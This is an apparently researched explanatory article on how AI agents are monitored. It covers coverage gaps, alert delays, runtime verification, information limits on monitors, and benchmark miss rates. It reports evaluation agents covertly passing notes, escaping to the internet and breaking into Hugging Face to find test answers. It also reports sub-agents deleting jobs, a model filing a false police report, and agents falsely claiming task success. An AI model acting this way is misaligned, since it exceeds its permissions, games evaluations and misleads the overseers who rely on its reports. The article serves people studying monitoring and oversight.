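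Anthropic's figures describe the system up to mid-July. On 31 August it announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier models as agents. Google DeepMind has proposed coverage as one of three measures for its own monitoring. It says that a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, but coverage can't be calculated without the total number of tasks.

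### Actions that left no record

A company that doesn't monitor an action when it happens can still review it later if it kept a record. Anthropic did this after finding that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. These classifiers screen conversations for misuse and are not agent monitors. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same fault also stopped flags from being logged, so an empty log would not have been evidence that there was no misuse. Anthropic then ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, this classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

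In another case, ai.rud.is recounts, Anthropic did not log the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

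### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The main evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitoring had until then focused on internal coding rather than research workloads.

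The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in an internal service that OpenAI had given them for installing software packages. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's cybersecurity tools raised an alert about the company's own network on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI connected the alert to the Hugging Face attack.

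Throughout that time, the misalignment monitors flagged nothing in these evaluations, but this was not evidence of good conduct because they had not checked any of the activity. OpenAI did have evidence about its coding agents, because it monitored most of their work, but that is weak evidence about a different model under different conditions. Littlewood and Strigini likewise objected to applying a reliability figure from one environment to another.

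Misconduct was also unusually likely in the unmonitored evaluations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, which the original evaluation lacked. This resembles the bottom row of the first table, where errors are concentrated in the unmonitored part.

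OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Its replay of the incident suggests that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the break-in. Better coverage might therefore have prevented the break-in, if somebody had acted on the alarm.

### What happens after a flag

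In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. This warning was correct, but it had no effect on the response to the July outage, because the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. They had identified the activity correctly but misjudged how serious it was, and the break-in began two weeks later.

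OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule would have favoured stopping the run on 27 June, because the responders had found that the activity was real. The rule will also interrupt some harmless work, and how well it works over time probably depends on how often that happens.

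Delays in review can also leave an action unflagged. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which OpenAI's monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Anthropic's human reviewers have worked days behind its agents. One of its models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September, so the action would have counted as unflagged for 72 days.

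When reviews are delayed, an action may have no flag only because nobody has checked it yet. If reviews run a week behind, a company learns almost nothing from them about what its agents did in the past week.

Alerts can also arrive when nobody is there to read them. For many workloads, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours. According to its incident report, the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data happened at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Friday evening in San Francisco. An alert held until nine on Monday morning would have waited about 59 hours, and most of the intrusion took place in that time.

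### Detection from end to end

For the company in the example to catch a wrong action in time, the monitor has to review it and flag it, the alert has to reach a person soon enough, and that person has to agree that something is wrong. Suppose that coverage is 85%, recall is 80%, 90% of true alerts reach somebody in time, and reviewers uphold 90% of those. The last two rates are only illustrative. The share of wrong actions that the company catches is then

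0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = about 0.55

Of the 500 wrong actions, the monitor reviews 425 and flags 340. About 306 of those alerts reach a person in time, and reviewers uphold about 275. The other 225 or so wrong actions go uncaught, but people would expect only 100 if a company reported just its monitor's recall.

Even a monitor that never missed an error would raise the share of errors caught to only 69%, because the other three losses would remain. If half of the errors fall in the unreviewed 15%, the share caught drops to 32% with the original monitor and about 41% with a perfect one.

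The multiplication is exact only if each rate applies to the errors that got through the previous stage. Reviewers may uphold 90% of alerts in a test full of obvious errors, but far fewer when people disagree about whether an action matters, as with the error on 27 June. Multiplying rates from separate tests can therefore give a figure that is too high.

The upper bound on the error rate also uses the lower figure instead of recall. For 10,000 actions with no confirmed error, this raises the bound from about 0.04% to about 0.055%, or to about 0.09% if the company catches only 32% of errors.

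### What keeps coverage down

Monitoring agents' actions costs money at every stage. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026), Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical for the bank. Even if the bank paid to do this, other companies would hold parts of the record and not share them.

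Keeping records also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests, each of which looks harmless by itself. Some of its customers have agreements under which it retains nothing, and they would lose that privacy.

A monitor then has to read the records. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident cost about $300 per transcript, based on totals that Hall and Thompson report, though a routine review would be much shallower. Anthropic's misuse classifiers originally added 23% to the computing cost of running its models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive analysis only on the small share it flags. OpenAI's probes save computation in the same way, but with somewhat lower recall.

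The time needed for human review is harder to reduce. The example monitor raises 875 flags per 10,000 actions, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need nearly four working weeks to review them. Anthropic uses a second automated stage to remove false alarms, which leaves about 50 cases a week for its researchers.

False alarms also make reviewers worse at their job. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of monitoring-centre staff suffer from burnout and that people routinely miss critical signals. If only 0.1% of an agent's actions are wrong, about 8 of every 508 flags from the example monitor are real errors. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so it would be hard to tell from their accuracy that they had stopped paying attention.

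Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor most heavily where a failure would do the most harm. They say companies currently allocate monitoring according to engineering budgets. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loans. Suppose the company in the example can review only 1,000 of its 10,000 actions. As before, 1,000 of the actions are refunds with a 23% error rate and 9,000 are lookups with a 3% error rate. Reviewing all the refunds would catch 184 errors, compared with about 40 from reviewing 1,000 actions at random.

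This works only if the company is right about where the errors are. OpenAI concentrated on coding agents and did not monitor its evaluations, and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in traffic it had chosen to sample lightly. A company that reviews only refunds will never learn from its monitor that lookups have become unreliable. It could move 100 of the 1,000 reviews to randomly chosen lookups, though it would then catch about 168 errors instead of 184. At the expected error rate, the monitor would find two or three real errors among those 100 lookups. If it found 16, the company would know that about a fifth of its lookups were wrong.

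## What can and cannot be decided from a record of actions

Even if the monitor reads every action and people respond to every flag, how accurate its verdicts can be depends on the question. A short program can answer some questions from the record without error, but when the record doesn't contain the answer, no monitor, however capable, can do better than guess.

### Rules that a program can check exactly

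Suppose an airline forbids its agent from issuing a refund before a supervisor approves it. If the log contains every tool call in order, and both approvals and refunds go through tools, a program can search the log for a refund with no approval before it. Finding none proves that the agent kept the rule, so there is no miss rate to estimate.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that an exact monitor, with no misses and no false alarms, exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a given sequence of actions breaks it. Rules about named tool calls are usually decidable. But no algorithm can always work out whether a script written by the agent would ever delete a booking, because it could then also work out whether any program eventually stops, which is impossible. A monitor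 that sees each action as the script runs, and can stop it, only has to recognise a deletion when the script attempts one. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions over judging its code in advance. Their theorem doesn't give an error rate for imperfect monitors, which may rarely be wrong about ordinary scripts.

The proof covers only the rule as written. Suppose the rule is that no refund can come before an approval. If the supervisor approves $68 and the agent then refunds $686, the agent has still followed the rule.

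### Verdicts while the agent is still working

Runtime verification is the study of how to check a running system against a formal rule. A monitor has access only to the run so far. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore give it three possible verdicts: "true" if the rule will hold however the run continues, "false" if it will fail however the run continues, and "?" otherwise. Later events can't change a "true" or "false" verdict.

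The kind of rule determines which verdicts are possible. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation is visible after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite number of steps can refute it, because the good thing may still happen. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines both kinds of property formally.

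| Rule for the airline's agent | Can a partial record show that the agent broke it? | Can a partial record show that the agent kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than $500 | Yes, at the first such refund | No, the next refund may be too large |
| Issue no refund before an approval | Yes, if a refund comes first | Yes, if an approval comes first |
| Eventually answer this passenger | No | Yes, at the first answer |
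| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of the run would settle whether the property holds. The first three rules in the table are monitorable. The last one isn't, because however long the run continues, the agent may still answer a waiting request later or ignore a future one. Amjad and colleagues conclude that for a rule of this form "no run-time monitor will ever be useful".

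Adding a deadline solves the problem. "Answer every request within 24 hours" is a safety property, and a log with timestamps will show the first breach. The problem also disappears once the run is over, because no further actions can follow. A refund conversation ends within minutes, so the airline can judge the complete record. For an agent that works on the same codebase for weeks, a clean verdict on a safety rule only means that the agent hasn't broken it yet.

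### One rule, step by step

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The approval rule can be written as

¬refund W approval

where ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until": the left side must hold until the right side happens, or for ever if it never does.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) checks linear temporal logic (LTL) rules on AI agents with a method called progression. After each step, a program rewrites the rule as what the rest of the run must still satisfy. If the rule is that no refund may be issued before an approval, an approval changes it to "true", a refund without one changes it to "false", and any other tool call leaves it unchanged.

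| Step | Run A | What remains of the rule | Run B | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up booking | ¬refund W approval | Look up booking | ¬refund W approval |
| 2 | Ask for approval | ¬refund W approval | Ask for approval | ¬refund W approval |
| 3 | Receive approval | true | Issue refund | false |
| 4 | Issue refund | true | Receive approval | false |

The late approval in run B doesn't change the verdict, which was already permanent. If either log stopped after step 2 with the agent still working, the verdict would be "?".

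Suppose that the agent in run A issues a second refund at step 5. The program still returns "true", since the rule asked for nothing more after the first approval. An airline that wants a separate approval for each refund has to add another rule:

□(refund → ○(¬refund W approval))

This means that at every step (□), if the agent issues a refund, then from the next step on (○) it must not issue another until it receives a new approval. The second refund would break this rule, but it is easy to write the weaker rule by mistake.

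*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies rules of this kind to a demonstration system from Google, in which a main agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. Under one rule, the first tool call after a handover to the greeting agent must be the greeting, and the next must return control to the weather agent. When all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of ten runs broke a rule. When the greeting and farewell agents used a small Llama model instead, some of ten runs did, and the program flagged them. The program didn't have to interpret the agents' wording, which varies from run to run. It also couldn't check whether New York was really sunny and 25°C, as one agent told the user, because the rules covered only the order of the tool calls.

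### When a model has to supply the facts

The approval rule is easy to check because a tool call either is a refund or isn't. The rule "Confirm the passenger's identity before discussing the booking" is harder to check because the confirmation may be a few sentences of conversation. A person or program has to read them and decide whether they count as confirmation.

Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label each step with the facts that hold there, such as "identity confirmed", and a program to check the order of the labels. They prove that the program's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always right if the labels are perfect. Otherwise, the verdicts are only as reliable as the labels, and labelling errors add up over a long record as wrong steps do over a long task.

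In three simulated environments (a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a set of science experiments), small language models that only supplied labels, combined with the checking program, found violations more accurately than the largest models did when judging the whole record. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably improve their accuracy, so keeping track of the order of events accounted for much of their difficulty.

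In another test, where the only difficulty was the order of events, models read artificial logs and judged whether one event followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell close to chance as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this simple rule even over long gaps, but they too became less accurate on a more complex rule.

The comparison somewhat favours the checking program. The ground truth came from the same program with perfect labels, so only labelling mistakes could lower the program's score. The judges in the artificial-log test also had no tools. A monitor that can run code could write its own checking program, which would probably be the best approach for an exact rule about the order of events.

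### Facts that never reached the record

An exact rule doesn't help if the relevant event isn't in the log. In a minimal example from Bollig, a system emits the signal *p* at every step. At some point an error may occur that the observer can't see, and the system keeps emitting *p* afterwards. A run with the error and a run without it produce the same observations forever, so no observer can tell them apart.

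Bollig also describes systems in which the observer can infer an unseen error. In one, the signal changes two steps after the error. In another, the signal eventually changes, but the delay has no limit, so the observer can never rule out a recent error from a normal-looking record.

Suppose an airline's agent issues a refund. The payment tool returns "completed" as soon as it accepts the request, and the bank rejects the payment an hour later. If no notice of the rejection reaches the agent, the record is the same as for a refund that arrived. The agent's chain of thought is unlikely to help, since the agent doesn't know about the rejection. To find the error, the airline would have to log the bank's response or verify the refund directly. If the bank does send a notice to the agent's inbox within a day, a monitor that waits a day can find the error.

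A monitor also cannot tell from the log alone whether the log is complete, so even the proof in the approval example depends on the assumption that the logging software recorded every action.

### Questions about two runs

Some properties of an agent's behaviour depend on how its runs compare with each other. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but must not let its answers depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday and busy on Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. Either offer is allowed, but a colleague who noticed the pattern could work out that there was an interview.

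The violation is the difference between the two runs. Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of runs a hyperproperty, and they call it 2-safety if two runs are enough to demonstrate any violation. The same structure appears when a company asks whether one customer's data influenced the answer another customer received.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this kind. An assistant that ignores the reasons for busy slots could also have offered Thursday, so a monitor that flagged that offer would sometimes raise a false alarm. The argument applies only when the assistant has some choice, because if the user had only one free slot, the offer couldn't depend on those reasons.

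In tests by Pandey and colleagues, nine language models almost always approved the individual actions but flagged the violation when given both runs together. None of the six existing guardrail systems in their survey compares runs.

A company can work around the theorem, but each method has a drawback. It could block every message the assistant sends after reading the calendar, which would stop the leak but make the assistant useless. It could also run the assistant twice with different calendar entries and compare the messages. But a language model's output varies by chance, so a single difference between two runs is weak evidence, and the company may need many runs to detect that the messages depend on the calendar.

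### A limit on any monitor that reads one record

The theorem about two-run properties applies to monitors that never raise false alarms, but real monitors do. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asks how well a monitor can do if it may both miss faults and raise false alarms. Xu measures this by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty runs that the monitor flags and the share of clean runs that it approves. Guessing scores 50%, and the example monitor, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, scores 87.5%.

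The limit depends on how different the records of clean and faulty runs are. Write P₀(A) for the chance that a clean run produces a record in some set A, and P₁(A) for the chance that a faulty run does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between these two chances for any choice of A. It is 0 if clean and faulty runs produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. Then

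balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

The proof takes three lines:

1. Let A be the set of records that the monitor approves, so that it approves clean runs with probability P₀(A) and faulty runs with probability P₁(A).
2. Its balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].
3. By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) is never more than TV.

A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly those records that are more likely to come from clean runs. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because the monitor's performance is then an average over monitors that cannot exceed the limit. The inequality is a classical result in statistics, as Xu acknowledges. The new part is using it to measure how much of the available information a monitor fails to use.

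As an illustration, suppose that the only clue to whether a refund arrived is the last message from the payment tool.

| Last message | When the refund arrived | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Completed" | 80% | 50% |
| "Pending" | 15% | 20% |
| "Timed out" | 5% | 30% |

"Completed" is the only value that appears more often when the refund arrived than when it failed. The difference is 30 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.30. No monitor that relies only on this record can have a balanced accuracy above 65%. The best monitor approves "completed" and flags everything else, which catches 50% of failed refunds and approves 80% of good ones. If 5% of refunds fail, its approval lowers the chance of failure only to about 3.2%.

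A company could demand a higher recall, but the monitor would then raise more false alarms. To catch 80% of the failed refunds, it would also have to flag at random some refunds marked "completed", and it would flag 68% of the good refunds as a result. The same limit implies that a monitor as good as the one in the running example can exist only if the records of wrong and correct actions have a TV of at least 0.75.

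A better record can raise this limit, but a more capable model can't. For example, if the payment tool's messages included the bank's final response, TV could rise to nearly 1.

### How much of the available information models used

Xu then measured how close language models come to the limit. In the test, a service with several customers receives a request for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and gives one in reply. The detail belongs to the customer who asked in a clean run and to another customer in a faulty run. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it.

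Xu built the test so that TV was known exactly. Each of the 40 kinds of detail had a list of four equally plausible values. The test software drew two and chose at random which belonged to the customer who asked. Clean and faulty runs were then equally likely to produce any given record, so TV was 0. To raise TV, Xu replaced a growing share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. When all the leaked values were of the wrong kind, TV was 1.

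At a TV of 0, all nine models performed at chance, which is the best any monitor can do there. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for the requested detail scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Much of this shortfall came from the instructions. Xu added a rule telling the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested with and without the rule, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The rule made no difference at a TV of 0, as the limit requires.

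In another experiment where clean and faulty records looked alike, Xu varied what additional information the monitor received. In some conditions, the monitor also saw a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. If the value stated in the answer changes too, the answer depended on that data.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | With the rule |
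|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine the second run) |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help. In a closer look at seven models, the imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, whereas random guesses from the list would have matched 25% of the time. The models mostly repeated the value they had just read.

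Even with a real second run, someone has to decide what to compare. Xu tested records in which the leak could appear either in the value the user requested or in a detail the assistant mentioned in passing. Models that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in the passing details. Models told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing details, but they also blocked 75.7% of clean exchanges, because an assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice. A company that monitors an agent by rerunning its tasks will therefore mainly find the kinds of influence it has thought to look for.

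Rerunning a task may also be expensive or unsafe. The airline can't send a refund twice to see what changes, so it would need a test copy of its payment system. An agent that recognised the copy might behave differently in it.

### A flaw that two model judges missed

In an earlier version of the test, Xu wrote the 40 pairs of values by hand. In 25 of the 28 pairs where the values had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger, higher-ranking or later one. If the order had been random, an imbalance this large would occur about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, without understanding the request. Two frontier language models reviewed all the pairs and missed this pattern, agreeing that nobody could tell from a single record which value was the leaked one.

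Xu found the bias with a simple count and rebuilt the test with random draws, which overturned three earlier results. For example, models that received the customer's true value without a comparison rule scored 90% on the original test but 68.2% on the repaired one, because they had been relying partly on the size of the value.

### How far these results reach

The limit is a theorem, so it holds for any monitor that reads one record. The scores are less general because they come from a single author's synthetic tests, most of them on two-line exchanges, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 that newer ones have since surpassed. When the models only had to give a verdict, Xu also capped their answers at 40 tokens, which left almost no room to reason first. The basic instructions asked whether an exchange was "safe to release", and a model might reasonably answer yes for an absurd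 but harmless-looking address. A current model with more room to reason might score well above 60.9%.

Some of the results carried over to other settings. Xu reproduced a real flaw in production AI server software that delivered one customer's data to another. Monitors that read one record again performed at chance, but with a second run and the comparison rule they scored just over 90% (the paper's main text and appendix give slightly different figures). On a different two-run property, whether a model's answer changes to match the user's opinion, the same method averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100% between models. A company would therefore have to test the method on its own monitor and for each property separately.

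### Information, knowledge and use

Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts, which have different remedies. The first arises when the record lacks necessary information, the second when the monitor lacks the knowledge to recognise information that is in the record, and the third when the monitor has everything it needs but doesn't use it.

| What went wrong | Xu's test | Models' average, and the limit | What would help |
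|---|---|---|---|
| Information absent | The leaked value looks like the customer's own | about 50%, limit 50% | A second run, a fuller log or a check outside the record |
| Knowledge absent | The leaked value is plausible, and only someone who knows the test software's settings could recognise it | 49.8%, limit 100% | Telling the monitor what to look for |
| Information unused | The leaked value is of the wrong kind | 60.9%, limit 100% | A more explicit instruction or a short program |

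In the payment example, suppose a monitor approves both "completed" and "pending". Its balanced accuracy is 62.5%, which is 37.5 points short of perfect. The record accounts for 35 of those points, and no change to the monitor would recover them. The other 2.5 come from approving "pending". If nobody told the monitor that pending refunds fail more often, it lacked knowledge, and if its instructions included this fact, it failed to use it. An airline that bought a stronger model would therefore recover at most 2.5 points.

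All three failures look like ordinary clean verdicts. Xu gave the models a third option, "cannot verify", for cases the record could not settle, but they chose it only 12.6% of the time. One small model instead approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean exchanges. Because a monitor will usually give an answer even when the record can't settle the question, a company that receives a clean verdict has to check whether the record could have shown a problem.

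## How often monitors miss wrong actions in tests

To measure a monitor's miss rate, researchers give it records of actions they already know to be right or wrong and count the wrong ones it passes. In published tests, some monitors missed a few percent of the errors and others missed nearly all. Much of the difference comes from the kind of error tested, so a good result on one kind is weak evidence about another. A miss rate also means little without the false-alarm rate from the same test.

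### Agents that wrongly report success

Advani found that 36% of failed tau2-bench runs were false successes, in which the agent claims to have done a task but the database shows otherwise. In another 44%, the agent admitted failure or deferred to a person, and the rest couldn't be classified from text patterns. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check the outcome. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check them, though Advani warns that telecom had only 15 cases and may differ in other ways.

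The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's chain of thought tended to contain arguments that the request should have worked, without a check of whether it had. Reading this reasoning would have given a monitor more reasons to approve.

Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed its task in about 100 false successes and 100 genuine ones. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.64 with the agent's closing message removed and 0.58 with it left in. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored at most 0.57 and 0.55. With so few runs, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the ranking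 of the judges is unreliable, but none came close to 1.

Even when the judges had the benchmark's own specification, including the list of expected actions, the best score was 0.63. In the terms of Xu's Oversight Gap paper, much of the shortfall seems to come from the judges not using information they had.

Much simpler classifiers did better. Advani trained them on labelled runs to detect false success from words and two-word phrases. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. One of these classifiers takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge.

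| Share of runs flagged for people to read | False successes the classifier caught | False successes the best judge caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

Advani reports that the classifiers found 4 to 8 times more false successes than the judges for the same human effort. The main reason is that the classifiers were trained on outcomes, while the judges took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A classifier trained on labelled runs from one service can learn which phrases and tool results often accompany a missing refund there. A version trained without the closing message was almost as accurate, so the classifier doesn't rely only on that message.

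Most of what the classifiers learned applied only to the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to 0.83. An airline could do the same, but it would first have to find 100 of its own false successes some other way.

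The ratio of 4 to 8 is probably too high. The reported figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs. If the judge had the same error rates on the classifier's mix of runs, its recall when flagging 10% of runs would rise from 13% to about 16%. The classifier's 72% recall also fits the AUROC of 0.94 that it reached when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. By a rough calculation, its recall on new tasks would be nearer 45%, about three times the judge's.

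If 7% of runs are false successes, a run that the classifier passes at the 10% level has about a 2.2% chance of being one, or about 4% on new tasks. A run that the judge passes has about a 6.5% chance, so the judge's approval barely lowers that chance from the original 7%.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% were recorded as "success". This supports the finding that false success is common. It doesn't support the finding that judges miss it, because all 200 runs that the AppWorld judges read were failures. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored no better than 0.5, so the reported 0.54 isn't evidence of a weak judge. The classifier's 0.95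 measures how well it identifies which failed agents had claimed success, which the database entry already records.

### A wrong value in a valid call

An agent can also be wrong without being deceptive, because it asked a tool about the wrong thing. Gurram (2026) tested this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Most of these tools always give the same output for the same input, so a program could work out the right answer and check the agent's calls, the resulting state and the values the agent reported.

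Gurram ran each task twice. In one of the two runs, the test software changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester in place of London. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and could notice the problem only from the tool's reply. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the true error rate by 22.1 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. Three language models judged the same runs by majority vote, and the error rate they found rose by only 2.5 points, from 67.2% to 69.7%.

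The judges were at a disadvantage because they compared each answer with a reference text that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not contain the right temperature. People who labelled 100 runs against the same descriptions agreed closely with one another, yet in 18 cases the majority label differed from the checking program's result. Gurram compared those cases with the recomputed tool outputs, which supported the program in 16 and the people in none. Agreement between labellers is therefore poor evidence that a test's ground truth is right.

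Gurram also tested a monitor made of fixed rules. One rule withholds the agent's answer after a second failed tool call. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a swapped argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the rule not firing is no evidence that the agent asked about the right city. Another rule withholds answers containing a number that no tool returned. It would not flag Manchester's temperature, because a tool did return that number.

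Gurram claimed in earlier versions of the paper that this monitor reduced agents' errors, but later withdrew the claim. Withholding answers always lowers the number of wrong answers users receive, even when the monitor chooses at random. When the checking program rescored one set of runs, 100 of the 186 answers the monitor had withheld were wrong. If the monitor had chosen 186 answers at random, about 130 would have been wrong.

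The error rates would not carry over to current agents. The tests used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the test software didn't tell them the names of the tools' parameters, which caused many failed calls. Missed errors in successful calls are likely to remain a problem for longer, because a rule that checks for failed calls can't detect them.

### Different kinds of misconduct

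*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair answers the same request, once with misconduct and once without. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had few misses and moderately more false alarms.

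The benchmark covers three kinds of misconduct. Monitors were best at detecting violations of safety rules and permissions, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. They often missed answers that a model had changed to match a hint in the question. To confirm that the hint was the cause, Yang and colleagues kept only cases where the same model answered correctly without the hint and gave the hinted wrong answer with it. The third kind is specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored. Rates of misses and false alarms for this kind were moderate overall but varied a lot between monitors.

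When a prompt required monitors to quote evidence for each flag, they missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms in that category, perhaps because an alarming phrase is easy to quote even when it is harmless. The prompt helped little with hinted answers, where there may be no single passage to quote.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on new examples of insecure code from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms. After the same training, it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A version trained on all three kinds still missed 70% of specification gaming in one test, compared with 49% before training. A company that trains its monitor on past incidents could therefore make it worse at recognising new ones.

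The benchmark is probably easier than monitoring in practice. For specification gaming, Yang and colleagues kept only cases where two experts agreed, which removes the borderline ones. However, they mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results largely exclude the most capable monitors.

### Moving the threshold

Most monitors have a threshold, or something equivalent, for how suspicious an action must be before they flag it. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Real figures exist for two such settings in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags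 and allows most of them.

Anthropic ran the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls and on 52 "overeager" actions, where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. The two stages together missed 17% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 actions.

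| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate 5%:** wrong actions passed | 33 | 85 |
| False alarms | 808 | 38 |
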